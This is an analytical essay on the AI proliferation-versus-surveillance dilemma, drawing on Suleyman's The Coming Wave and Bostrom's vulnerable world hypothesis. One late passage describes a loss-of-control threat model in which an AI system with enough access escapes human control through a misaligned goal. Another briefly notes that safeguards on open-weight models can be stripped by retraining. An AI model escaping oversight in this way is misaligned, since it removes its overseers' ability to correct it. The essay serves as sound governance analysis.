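# The dilemma between open AI proliferation and surveillance-based control

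## What the dilemma says

The dilemma between open proliferation and surveillance-based control is an argument in the politics of technology, now made mostly about artificial intelligence (AI). According to the argument, if powerful AI spreads to everyone who wants it, someone will eventually use it to cause a catastrophe. But stopping the spread would require so much surveillance, and give so few people so much power, that the result would be a dystopia. Proliferation means the spread of a capability to more people, groups and states, whether by publication, copying, theft or independent development. Surveillance-based control means preventing dangerous uses by watching people, data or equipment closely enough to step in beforehand.

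The best-known statement of the argument is in *The Coming Wave* (2023), by Mustafa Suleyman and the writer and publisher Michael Bhaskar. Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI. The argument's main philosophical source is Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" (2019), the idea that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless policing and global governance become far stronger.

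### Suleyman's argument

Suleyman and Bhaskar argue that almost every foundational technology, from the plow to the telephone, has become cheaper and easier to use and then spread widely. They expect the same of AI and of synthetic biology, the design and engineering of organisms, and they think the consequences will be worse this time because these technologies let a few people do disproportionate harm. Suleyman recalls a university seminar, shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic, at which a professor described DNA synthesizers that cost a few tens of thousands of dollars and fit on a garage bench. The professor concluded that a single person today probably "has the capacity to kill a billion people". The claim shook Suleyman, but he offers no support for the figure beyond the speaker's experience.

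He and Bhaskar concede that any one such disaster may be unlikely. They reach catastrophe "sooner or later" because the risks accumulate, and a little arithmetic shows how. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe were 1% every year, independently of other years. The chance of getting through 50 years unharmed would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 60%, which leaves a 40% chance of at least one catastrophe. Over a century that chance rises to 63%. But this works only if the yearly risk stays up. If it started at 1% and halved every year as defences improved, the total would never reach 2%, however long one waited. (The 1% is an illustration; nobody has measured the real figure.)

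Suleyman and Bhaskar expect some countries to respond to such a risk with authoritarian control, including surveillance that reaches deep into private life and may gradually extend to everyone, all the time. They expect others to try bans and moratoriums, which they think are unlikely to hold because the technologies are too valuable for any state or company to give up unilaterally. This objection does not apply to a halt that rivals adopt together, if each can check that the others comply.

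In their view, even a ban that held would be dangerous, because technologically stagnant societies are "historically unstable and prone to collapse" and eventually lose the ability to solve their problems. They use this argument to rule out the obvious solution, which is to stop building, but it is the least developed part of their case. Their opening chapter gives it two sentences and no example. The argument also concerns societies that stop developing technology in general, and a country that paused one class of AI models while continuing to develop medicine, energy and the rest of computing would hardly be stagnant.

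The book's glossary gives Suleyman and Bhaskar's definitions of the three terms that matter most:

- Containment is "the ability to monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies".
- The dilemma is the growing likelihood of catastrophe or dystopia both from new technologies and from their absence.
- The narrow path is the possibility of a balance between openness and closure that avoids both outcomes.

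The second definition is about whether to have the technology, while the third is about how widely to share it. The two questions are easy to confuse, and Suleyman and Bhaskar move between them within a page. Most of the later debate concerns sharing. Suleyman and Bhaskar think the narrow path shrinks as the technology gets cheaper and stronger. They end the chapter with more a hope than an argument, saying that containment looks impossible yet "must be possible". Their ten steps towards containment, from computer code to treaties, are an outline plan.

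### Open-weight and closed models

How openly an AI model is shared depends largely on who has access to its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it turns an input into an output. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and offers access only through its own service, so it can monitor users, refuse requests or ban people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, data and code are free for any purpose.

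Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a current open-weight model. Moonshot put the weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active at a time. Anyone may download it, but few people own the machines to run it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that running and retraining the largest open-weight models takes substantial expertise and compute (chips and computing time), so for now the added danger lies mostly with well-resourced actors.

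The developer of a closed model can withdraw it after release, as Anthropic, a US company, did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. On June 12 Anthropic disabled access to Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5, after the US government ordered it to suspend access for all non-US nationals, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that Fable 5 returned worldwide at the end of the month. Nobody could now withdraw Kimi K3.1 Pro in the same way. But one order to one company, which the government had not published, cut off users around the world, and people on the other side of the dilemma worry about that kind of power.

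Releasing a model's weights is irreversible because they are a file that people can copy at almost no cost and run without any contact with the developer. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the old version because outside evaluators found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem in April 2024, when they released WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test, But Now It’s Everywhere*, several people had already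 downloaded it, and Android Authority described copies back on GitHub and Hugging Face.

Bengio and colleagues think that removing a model from the big hosting sites is a significant barrier to casual wrongdoers, though a motivated one will still find a copy. Model safeguards, the measures that stop an AI model from helping with harm, are less effective than takedowns after release, because anyone with the weights can switch off the filters around the model and retrain it to stop refusing requests.

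A closed model's weights can be stolen, which would give the thief everything that an open release gives away. Bengio and colleagues doubt that AI data centres could withstand the best-resourced attackers, although they knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025. Still, a developer can't undo an open release, which is a reason to wait when the danger is unclear. Waiting also delays the benefits of open weights, which let outsiders check developers' claims and keep AI from belonging to a handful of firms and countries.

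*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that some models might enable acute misuse if developers released their weights, and that other models might concentrate a great deal of power if developers kept them closed. If these are mostly different models, developers can keep the first kind closed and release the second. The dilemma is harder to avoid when a single model poses both risks, and the most capable models are the most likely to do so.

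### The argument in three premises

Stripped of its history, the argument has three premises:

1. If powerful AI spreads unchecked, catastrophe becomes likely.
2. Only pervasive surveillance and centralized power can prevent the spread.
3. Pervasive surveillance and centralized power are a dystopia or lead to one.

The conclusion that we should expect catastrophe or dystopia requires a fourth premise, that the spread will be either unchecked or prevented. Premise 1 covers only the first case, and premises 2 and 3 cover only the second. Adding the fourth premise makes the argument valid, in a form called a constructive dilemma: A or B; if A then C; if B then D; therefore C or D. Without it, the other three premises can be true and the conclusion false. For example, a dangerous capability might reach forty governments and a few hundred laboratories, but only ten years after its invention, when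 hospitals already have the vaccines and software companies have fixed the security holes. The spread would then be neither unchecked nor prevented.

Suleyman and Bhaskar don't assert the missing premise, and doing so would conflict with their recommendation of a narrow path. They write about likelihoods and a middle way that gets harder. Premise 2 is also stronger than their prediction about surveillance. They expect *some* countries to respond with surveillance, while the premise rules out every milder method. A claim that strong has to come from Bostrom.

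So there are four ways out.

One response is to deny premise 1 and let the capability spread into a society that can withstand the harm. This is usually called resilience, which Bengio and colleagues define as how well a society can block or absorb harm, recover from it and adapt. Their examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA and preparing response plans for cyberattacks. Tse and colleagues note that open weights can help, because defenders can run a model on their own machines to look for weaknesses. Much depends on timing, since defences must be in place before an attack to answer premise 1. Much also depends on the type of harm, since people can patch software in days but can't fix the human body's vulnerabilities the same way. Bengio and colleagues describe present efforts as uneven and largely untested.

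Someone who accepts that unchecked spread would be disastrous can still deny premise 2. Perhaps a state can prevent the worst of it by monitoring only the few places that produce the most powerful models. This depends on those places staying few and on other countries monitoring theirs too. Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025), in their review of *The Coming Wave*, object that a state cannot expect to contain a technology alone when almost anyone may end up using its rivals' advances, and they conclude that containment must be international. The measures they consider range from lesser forms of cooperation to a world government. A world government would bring back centralized power, which somewhat supports premise 2.

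Denying premise 3 is less popular, at least among people who worry about the dilemma. Those who deny it accept that the state must watch a great deal, but they think courts, legislatures and independent inspectors can prevent abuses of this surveillance. They have to show that these checks would survive an emergency, when the pressure to suspend them is greatest, and that the system could still be corrected under later governments, including ones its founders would not have trusted with it.

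The last way out accepts all three premises but rejects the assumption that spread is all or nothing. Even delaying spread may help a lot. A developer can release a model to a small group first and then to larger ones, watching for trouble before taking the step that nobody can reverse. In his review of *The Coming Wave*, Brad Worley, a US Air Force captain, complains that the book overstates the threat and leaves out incremental adaptation, which could lead to outcomes other than the extremes it describes. This seems a fair criticism of the argument's mood, though gradual adaptation helps only against harms that arrive gradually or leave survivors to learn from them. Delay and resilience also work best together, because the benefit of a delay depends on what defenders build during it.

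### Three meanings of "control"

Part of the dilemma's force comes from the word "control", which covers at least three arrangements that have little to do with one another.

Watching everyone means monitoring the messages, purchases or movements of whole populations to find the rare person planning an atrocity. Watching a few facilities means observing companies and their staff by inspecting chip factories, large data centres or DNA suppliers. Concentrating ownership means a few firms or governments hold the powerful models and decide who may use them. This needs no inspectors, and it already exists to some degree with closed models.

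Each form of control carries different dangers. Population-wide monitoring threatens privacy and dissent. Inspecting facilities mostly threatens trade secrets and, when the inspections cross borders, military secrets. Concentrated ownership threatens everyone who depends on the owner, as Anthropic's foreign customers found in June, and could do so even in a country with excellent privacy laws. One arrangement can also turn into another. For example, a company whose closed model serves much of the population can read what those people type, and Casper and colleagues count identity checks and monitoring for misuse among the advantages of closed models.

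Premise 2 is most believable when "control" means inspecting facilities or keeping the strongest models in a few hands, since it is hard to see how anyone could stop the spread without at least one of these. Premise 3 is most believable when "control" means watching everyone. If the word changes meaning between the two premises, no conclusion follows from combining them. The milder measures might fail to stop the spread or might grow into watching everyone, but neither is true by definition, so defenders of the argument must show one or the other.

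Different kinds of evidence bear on each step. Premise 1 can be assessed by measuring how quickly capabilities spread and by running experiments on uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with an AI model than without it. The record of nuclear, chemical and biological arms inspection bears on premise 2, as do engineering tests of whether inspectors can verify what a data centre is doing without reading everything inside it. The evidence on premise 3 includes the history of mass surveillance, with what it prevented and what harm it did, and the relevant philosophical arguments concern political orders that nobody can later correct. The all-or-nothing assumption can be examined using mathematical models of when to release or restrict a dangerous technology, and by looking at companies and governments, which already restrict some AI models and release others.

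## Bostrom's argument that some technologies would require mass surveillance

The strongest case for premise 2 comes from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), a philosophy paper that is mostly not about AI. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and the rest have been shades of gray (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than caution, and nobody can put a ball back once it is out.

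### The "easy nukes" thought experiment

Bostrom asks what would have happened if a nuclear bomb had needed only a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933, after reading that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine". Physicists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make.

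Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret, but he could hardly have persuaded his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. Even if he had won over Einstein and then President Roosevelt, and the US government had banned nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories, the expelled physicists would have speculated about the reason. Some would have worked it out, and scientists abroad would have made the discovery independently. The government could then have tried to remove the ingredients, but no civilization can do without metal, and bits of glass would have remained for a long time.

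Bostrom expects that the destruction of a few cities would lead to on-the-spot executions for possessing banned materials, well-paid informers, police raids on homes and constant digital monitoring. He calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can assemble a bomb from the ruins.

The story is less far-fetched than it sounds. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Michael Nielsen (2023) calculates that the energy in a one-kiloton explosion would cost around $50,000 if bought as electricity. The obstacle to building a bomb is therefore the fissile material, not the cost of energy, and in 1933 it was not obvious that this obstacle would exist.

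### The hypothesis itself

Put loosely, the vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom's exact version is a conditional. If technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization "extremely likely", unless the world has sufficiently left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is the condition we live in now, and it has three features:

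- States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has limited capacity for global governance, with no reliable way to solve coordination problems when states' vital security interests are at stake.
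- Motives are diverse. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Today 15% of the population is about 1.2 billion people, which as a share of humanity is more than double the toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu combined. World GDP fell by at most 15% in the Great Depression. Bostrom deliberately sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know how bad the default outcome must be to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic surveillance or a world government. He thinks even people who deeply distrust surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of a whole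 region.

Because of the "unless", the hypothesis can be true without civilization being doomed. A vulnerability can also close, for example when someone invents an affordable defence.

### Four ways to be vulnerable

Easy nukes are an example of what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will very probably devastate civilization with it. The more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to use and still create this vulnerability. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if they could use that year to make a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, he thinks civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years.

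In a Type-2a vulnerability, or "safe first strike", the danger comes from powerful actors with ordinary motives. Strategists widely believe that the Cold War became more stable once both superpowers could retaliate from submarines after losing everything on land. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whichever side struck first would have survived almost unharmed, and each would have had reason to fear that the other was about to strike.

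In Type-2b, "worse global warming", a great many actors each gain from doing a little damage, and the combined damage is devastating. Bostrom's example is a climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than the real one, in which the planet would warm by 15 or 20°C instead of 3°C.

Finally, a Type-0 vulnerability, or "surprising strangelets", is an accident. A physics experiment might convert the whole planet into an exotic form of matter, although physicists had calculated that it wouldn't. Such calculations can be wrong. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute nothing. Before the first atomic test, in 1945, physicists had also calculated that a nuclear explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere, and luckily they were right.

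Bostrom uses Type-0 only for bad luck, where the people in charge would have gone ahead even if they had all been able to coordinate. If they knew of the risk and took it because they feared that a rival would develop the technology first, he classifies the case as Type-2a. This distinction is important for AI.

### Why milder remedies are not enough

Bostrom next looks for remedies that would work against any black ball. Halting all technological development would mean ending inventive activity nearly everywhere, since he counts even scientific ideas and institutional designs as technology. He considers that unrealistic, and so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. He does favour giving up particular lines of research, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, which might make nuclear power slightly cheaper but would make bomb material easier to produce.

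This selective approach is part of what he calls differential technological development, slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. It makes sense even if everything that can be invented will be, because the order still matters. A fast way of making vaccines is much more useful if it arrives before an easy way of making pathogens. (In the urn metaphor, Bostrom gives the balls textures that hint at their colour, so that people have some basis for choosing among them.) But a head start helps only temporarily if attack remains easier than defence even with the best possible technology. Another problem, according to Nielsen, is that nobody has worked out how to make protective technology profitable. Safety is largely a public good, so markets undersupply it, and he suggests considering a tax on AI companies for the harms they impose on others.

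Changing people's motives would reduce the risk less than one might expect. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10%. He explains this only by saying that the number of attackers needed is uncertain over "several orders of magnitude", but we can reconstruct the arithmetic. Suppose that devastation takes anywhere from one attacker to the entire residual, and that each tenfold range (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) is equally likely. Halving the residual then helps only if the number needed lies between the new size and the old one, which differ by a factor of two. Since the base-10 logarithm of 2 is 0.30, this interval covers 0.30 of a tenfold range. With three such ranges the risk falls by 0.30 ÷ 3, or 10%, and with six it falls by 0.30 ÷ 6, or 5%.

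Bostrom also thinks it plausible that the residual includes more than one person in a million. One in a million is 8,000 people in a world of about 8 billion. There are 3.9 tenfold ranges between 1 and 8,000, so halving the residual to 4,000 would remove about 8% of the risk. Even a 99% reduction, to 80 people, would remove only about half. These estimates assume that the risk is spread evenly across the tenfold ranges. If most black balls required thousands of attackers, halving the residual would reduce the risk far more.

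Motives matter more when the dangerous actors are a few states. Bostrom remarks that the possibility of a safe first strike would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. In a scenario like a worse version of global warming, nearly everyone is tempted to take the harmful action. He guesses that saving less than 1% of annual income might be enough to get half the world's population to do so.

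Secrecy fails because other people can make the same discovery. Restricting materials works well against real nuclear weapons, but it wouldn't work if the ingredients were in every house. Deterrence makes sense against most criminals, but what Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual" by definition includes people who would cause mass destruction and accept the punishment.

The argument shows that no milder remedy works against every technology, but one may still work against a particular technology. For AI, a lot depends on whether the ingredients are hard to get, like plutonium, or easy to get, like window glass. Training the most capable models takes large numbers of advanced chips, which a government can count and perhaps control. A finished open-weight model is a file, so it is closer to glass once ordinary computers can run it.

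### Preventive policing and the High-tech Panopticon

That leaves two general remedies, which are the two capacities missing from the semi-anarchic condition: near-perfect preventive policing and effective global governance.

Bostrom thinks that easy nukes might require both mass surveillance and global governance. Each state would have to police its own population, and a single state that refused would be a haven for attackers, so something would have to compel it. He says this compulsion would apply even to a well-run country whose constitution guarantees privacy. Watching citizens would do little to prevent a safe first strike, because the state is the danger, and stronger domestic control may even make wars worse. The remedy there is global governance, which is also the main remedy for worse global warming, since emissions build up slowly and governments can punish polluters afterwards.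 Neither surveillance nor global governance would do much about surprising strangelets, because well-coordinated governments would have approved the experiment. Universal real-time surveillance is therefore central to only one of the four types of vulnerability, easy nukes.

For that type, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that upload continuously. AI software works out what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby, then sends anything suspicious to a human "freedom officer". The officer can question the wearer, ask for a better view or send a drone or the police. The software blurs intimate body parts, and other people and programs monitor the officers for abuse. Bostrom told the interviewer Spencer Greenberg in Cognitive Revolution's *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom* that he chose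 the name "freedom tag" to emphasize the device's "Orwellian character".

The Panopticon would stop anyone who starts building the bomb, even if everyone already knows how, but it wouldn't prevent the technology from spreading. Bostrom's claim therefore differs a little from premise 2, since he thinks the spread of some technologies can't be prevented at all.

The system would also have to be almost perfect. Stopping 99% of attackers would only about halve the risk, as would reducing the number of would-be attackers by 99%. If 8,000 attackers acted independently and one success were enough to devastate civilization, police would need about a 99.999% chance of stopping each attacker to have a 90% chance of stopping them all.

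Bostrom says that if the price fell to around $140 per person per year, the system could monitor everyone for less than 1% of world GDP. When the paper came out, world GDP was roughly $88 trillion at market exchange rates, so monitoring the 7.7 billion people then alive would have cost about 1.2% of it, slightly more than he claimed. His claim was correct at purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries: world GDP was then roughly $135 trillion and the cost about 0.8%. Growth and inflation have since raised nominal GDP to around $120 trillion, so monitoring 8 billion people would now cost $1.12 trillion a year, or just under 1% of GDP. At purchasing-power parity, it would cost less than 0.6%.

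Nominal GDP is the better measure for cameras and chips, which trade at world prices, while GDP at purchasing-power parity is better for the officers' wages. The $140 is an assumption, not an estimate of what the system would cost. A worldwide average also obscures which countries would struggle to pay. In a country that produces $1,000 per person, $140 is 14% of the economy, so rich countries would presumably have to fund the surveillance of poor ones. Bostrom expects the system to save money overall by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime.

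He also considers locking people up in advance if unreliable indicators suggest more than a 1% chance that they will try to destroy a city. He thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would strongly support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would be 800,000 innocent prisoners.

### Building it in advance

Bostrom argues that waiting for a specific danger before building a surveillance system may leave too little time. The system would take many years to build, but a biology laboratory might publish a paper one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could use it for mass murder. The authorities could then have only days or even hours to respond. He also doubts that global governance will appear when needed, because the superpowers achieved only limited disarmament despite decades under an undisputed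 threat of nuclear annihilation.

He therefore raises the possibility of building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused until it is needed. He admits that this amounts to "turnkey totalitarianism", but he offers two replies. Designers could require several independent parties to consent before the system operates, and could limit officials to the information they need. A careful project started in calm times might also pre-empt a worse one started in a panic. Many critics find this unconvincing. For instance, *on the vulnerable world hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the danger of totalitarian lock-in, a political order that nobody can correct or remove.

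Even setting that danger aside, a standby system helps only if the warning time is neither too long nor too short. Governments with ten years' notice could build the system after the alarm. If there is no notice because the discoverer is also the attacker, only a system that was already running could help. And a Panopticon that could start within hours would hardly be dormant, since billions of people would already need to have the tags and be willing to put them on.

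### What Bostrom leaves open

Shortly after a TED talk in April 2019, Bostrom told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance", although headlines made it sound like a campaign for it (*Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*). He said that the paper describes two weaknesses in the world order and what a general ability to deal with them would require. At TED, Futurism reported, he had spoken of "huge downsides and indeed massive risks".

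Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He offers it as one reason for stronger policing and global governance, to be weighed against opposing reasons that he mostly leaves out. He also says that targeted measures give partial protection. For example, governments could require background checks in certain biology laboratories, and a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order so that customers didn't need their own machines. He thinks it might be prudent to begin with such measures, but warns that they cover only some scenarios and may not last.

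Bostrom's later comments are also noncommittal. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, he said his gut sympathies were with the punks who defy the state, but that he didn't really know what would make the future go best.

Bostrom argues that *some* possible technologies would require mass surveillance. Citing him for premise 2 goes beyond his claim, because the premise holds only if AI is one of those technologies.

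### What a thought experiment can establish

I think it is hard to dispute what the easy nukes scenario shows, which is that humanity has survived so far partly because of a fact of physics that nobody chose, and that our institutions had no plan for nuclear weapons being easy to make. Nielsen adds the example of a planet, of a kind that might actually exist, with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants might never have seen a fire, and would find the idea absurd until they had learned a good deal of chemistry. After that, one of them could set the whole landscape alight with a little oxygen and a strong spark. Nielsen has made only rough checks of the chemistry, but the example suggests that our inability to think of a black ball is a poor argument that none exist.

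The thought experiment can't provide a probability. Nielsen notes that the hypothesis isn't testable in the usual sense, because it concerns all possible future technologies. The same is true of its rough opposite, which he calls the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that such near-inevitable ruin is extremely unlikely even under present institutions. The word "sufficiently" in Bostrom's hypothesis makes testing even harder, because if a dangerous technology arrived and civilization survived, a defender could always say that the world had sufficiently left the semi-anarchic condition.

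The urn is also misleading, because it could contain black balls that nobody ever draws. Bostrom says that if we keep drawing, we will eventually reach any black ball that is there. But Nielsen (2026) argues in *Which Future?* that people will never invent most possible technologies, because the number of possible designs grows exponentially.

The other problem is that a ball's colour depends on the society that draws it. Fire would be far more destructive without flame-resistant materials, building codes and fire brigades, and Nielsen says that the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety by 2014. He would rather ask how vulnerable the world is than whether it is vulnerable. I find his question more useful because it allows for resilience, which Bostrom's yes-or-no version tends to hide.

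The thought experiment's conclusion depends above all on its assumptions: the ingredients are available everywhere, the method is publicly known, one person can act alone, and no defence exists. If all of these hold, it is hard to see what could work other than intense surveillance. Anyone applying the argument to a real technology has to check whether each assumption holds.

### How well AI fits

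In the urn metaphor, AI is more like a faster way of drawing balls than a ball itself. Nielsen worries most about this. Slow human researchers found every threat we know of, and a superintelligent AI might find new ones ten or a hundred times faster. Bostrom similarly said in the Cognitive Revolution interview that if there is a black ball, it probably comes from something that AI of intermediate ability makes possible, such as a tool for designing biological weapons. But in Gulan Media's *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan*, an interview that was online by February 2026, he judged that AI and biotechnology were "still at least a little bit off" from civilization-destroying vulnerability.

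AI poses a Type-1 danger mainly through what it helps people make. In the model in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), AI speeds up design work, but the supply of materials and the laws of physics still impose hard limits, so AI doesn't make nuclear weapons easy to build. Biology is more worrying because the materials are easier to get. However, in *AI #156 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses a trial of 153 novices in which those with mid-2025 AI models were no more likely to complete three core laboratory tasks than those with only the internet.

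*Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) argues that dangerous AI capabilities will diffuse gradually from the major laboratories, unlike a sudden discovery of easy nukes. That seems right about the models themselves and would leave some time for defences, but a recipe that someone finds with a model's help could spread in an afternoon.

AI fits Type-2a better. Bostrom gives the example of a race to build superintelligence, in which the leading developer must either launch a system before it is safe or lose the lead to someone more reckless. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists racing among the factors that worsen AI risks, along with new weapons that could undermine nuclear deterrence. Such weapons would come close to allowing a literal safe first strike. The general remedy for Type-2a is global governance, but Bostrom's recent suggestion is much milder. He told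 Gulan Media that Chinese investors might buy shares in American AI companies, and Americans in Chinese ones, so that each side would gain from the other's success.

The case for Type-2b is more speculative. Companies and individuals might each hand a little more over to AI because their competitors do, producing a combined result that nobody wanted. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists competitive deployment and interactions among deployed systems among the possible mechanisms, but warns that many catastrophic scenarios depend on capabilities nobody has yet demonstrated. It isn't clear that the small harms would add up to anything like the death of 15% of humanity.

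Loss of control over an AI system would be a Type-2a vulnerability by Bostrom's definition if developers went ahead despite the risk because they expected their rivals to. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a future "state of vulnerability" in which a system has enough ability and access to escape human control, and only a malfunction or a misaligned goal is needed to set off the disaster. This resembles Type-0 because nobody intends the outcome, but the risk is hardly hidden, since developers have discussed it for years. The people who would have to be restrained are a small number of developers and governments, and putting a freedom tag on everyone else would not restrain them.

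## Objections that surveillance and central power are themselves catastrophic risks

Even if a technology met all of Bostrom's conditions, building the Panopticon could still be a mistake, because whoever ran it would have enough power to cause a catastrophe themselves. This argument, which critics have made in several ways, bears on premise 3, the claim that pervasive surveillance and centralized power are a dystopia or lead to one.

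### What Bostrom concedes

Bostrom accepts much of premise 3. He writes that better methods of social control could protect despots from rebellion, and that universal surveillance could let an intolerant majority impose its views on every part of life. People who thought everything they did was recorded might become guarded and conventional. He also calls a world government a single point of failure. If a bad enough ideology or interest group captured it, political progress might end, since the regime would never have to let anyone try an alternative. Still, he thinks some added risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting in return for general protection against black balls.

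Bostrom's critics and defenders disagree about how far he recommends any of this. Maxwell Tabarrok's *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (2022) treats the Panopticon as Bostrom's plan. A commenter objected that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only for a special kind of black ball, such as a pathogen that could kill billions after one malicious release. Tabarrok admitted some sloppy wording, but pointed to Bostrom's policy recommendations, where Bostrom writes that a general ability to handle black balls would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". Milan Ćirković defends Bostrom in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, saying that his measures raise the potential for totalitarianism only in proportion to the threat.

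The commenter is right that the paper's argument is conditional throughout. But this affects Tabarrok's case less than one might expect, because he argues that a global surveillance state would probably increase existential risk (the risk of extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects). It would therefore be a bad idea even for someone who cared only about reducing that risk. If he is right, Bostrom's remedy fails even in a vulnerable world.

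### Governments as mass killers

Tabarrok says that states were responsible for the human-made events that came closest to Bostrom's threshold for devastation, the death of 15% of humanity. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10% of the people then alive. The Soviet Union and Communist China together probably killed more than 100 million people, and the Khmer Rouge executed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's population. A world surveillance state would give unprecedented power to the kind of actor with the worst record of mass killing.

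This record is weaker evidence than it looks, because until recently only states could kill on that scale, and easy nukes would change that. Some of the cases also support global governance. The Mongols conquered their neighbours because no higher authority could stop them, though the killings inside the Soviet Union, China and Cambodia do count against it. Hughes (2008), in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, complained of a libertarian bias among people who study catastrophic risk, and argued that both anarchy and government carry risks.

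Tabarrok's argument from incentives is better. A state can prevent catastrophe for centuries only if it stays in power that long, so it would have reason to crush dissent, blame scapegoats and block even harmless inventions that might enrich a rival group. It would also want nuclear weapons and a vast surveillance AI, which are among the technologies it is supposed to protect people from, and it would have reason to look for more such technologies.

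A state with the power to prevent a catastrophe might also not use it. Governments could already stop subsidizing fossil fuels and wasteful farming, but small, organized groups benefit from the subsidies and most voters don't notice the cost. A world state could spread the cost of such favours over billions more people.

One commenter replied that a state with immensely powerful AI would have no reason to execute dissenters, since they couldn't threaten it. Tabarrok answered that this amounts to assuming that an aligned superintelligence is running the world. Another commenter suggested strong surveillance of particular activities for a limited, unusually dangerous period. Tabarrok replied that nobody has a reliable way to take such powers back afterwards.

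Tabarrok's argument works best against a state with general powers over everyone, and is much weaker against an agency that has no army and inspects DNA suppliers or nuclear plants. He largely agrees, accepting that treaties and monitoring have restrained nuclear weapons and that modest international policing might deal with the most obvious dangers.

### Lock-in and the single point of failure

Most bad governments eventually end or become less harsh. In *What the Future Holds*, the economist Bryan Caplan notes that the main totalitarian regimes did not last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and life in China became relatively normal after Mao. Caplan credits succession and the existence of freer, richer countries, which gave the new leaders something to compare their own system with. A world government would have no other countries to be compared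 with. People would also have nowhere to escape to, as the legal scholar Ilya Somin points out in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government*.

Caplan attached probabilities to this worry in "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next 1,000 years and last for 1,000 years or more. If the number of independent countries doesn't fall, his estimate drops to 0.1%. If it falls to one, the estimate rises to 25%. (These figures together imply that he gives a single world government at most about a 20% chance, since 20% of 25% is already 5%.)

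Caplan admits that his numbers involve a lot of guesswork. They also don't show that unification would *cause* a 250-fold increase in risk. A totalitarian power could unify the world by conquering every other country, in which case the tyranny would come before the unification. The risk would presumably be lower than 25% for a federation that democracies built slowly and by consent, though he doesn't estimate it.

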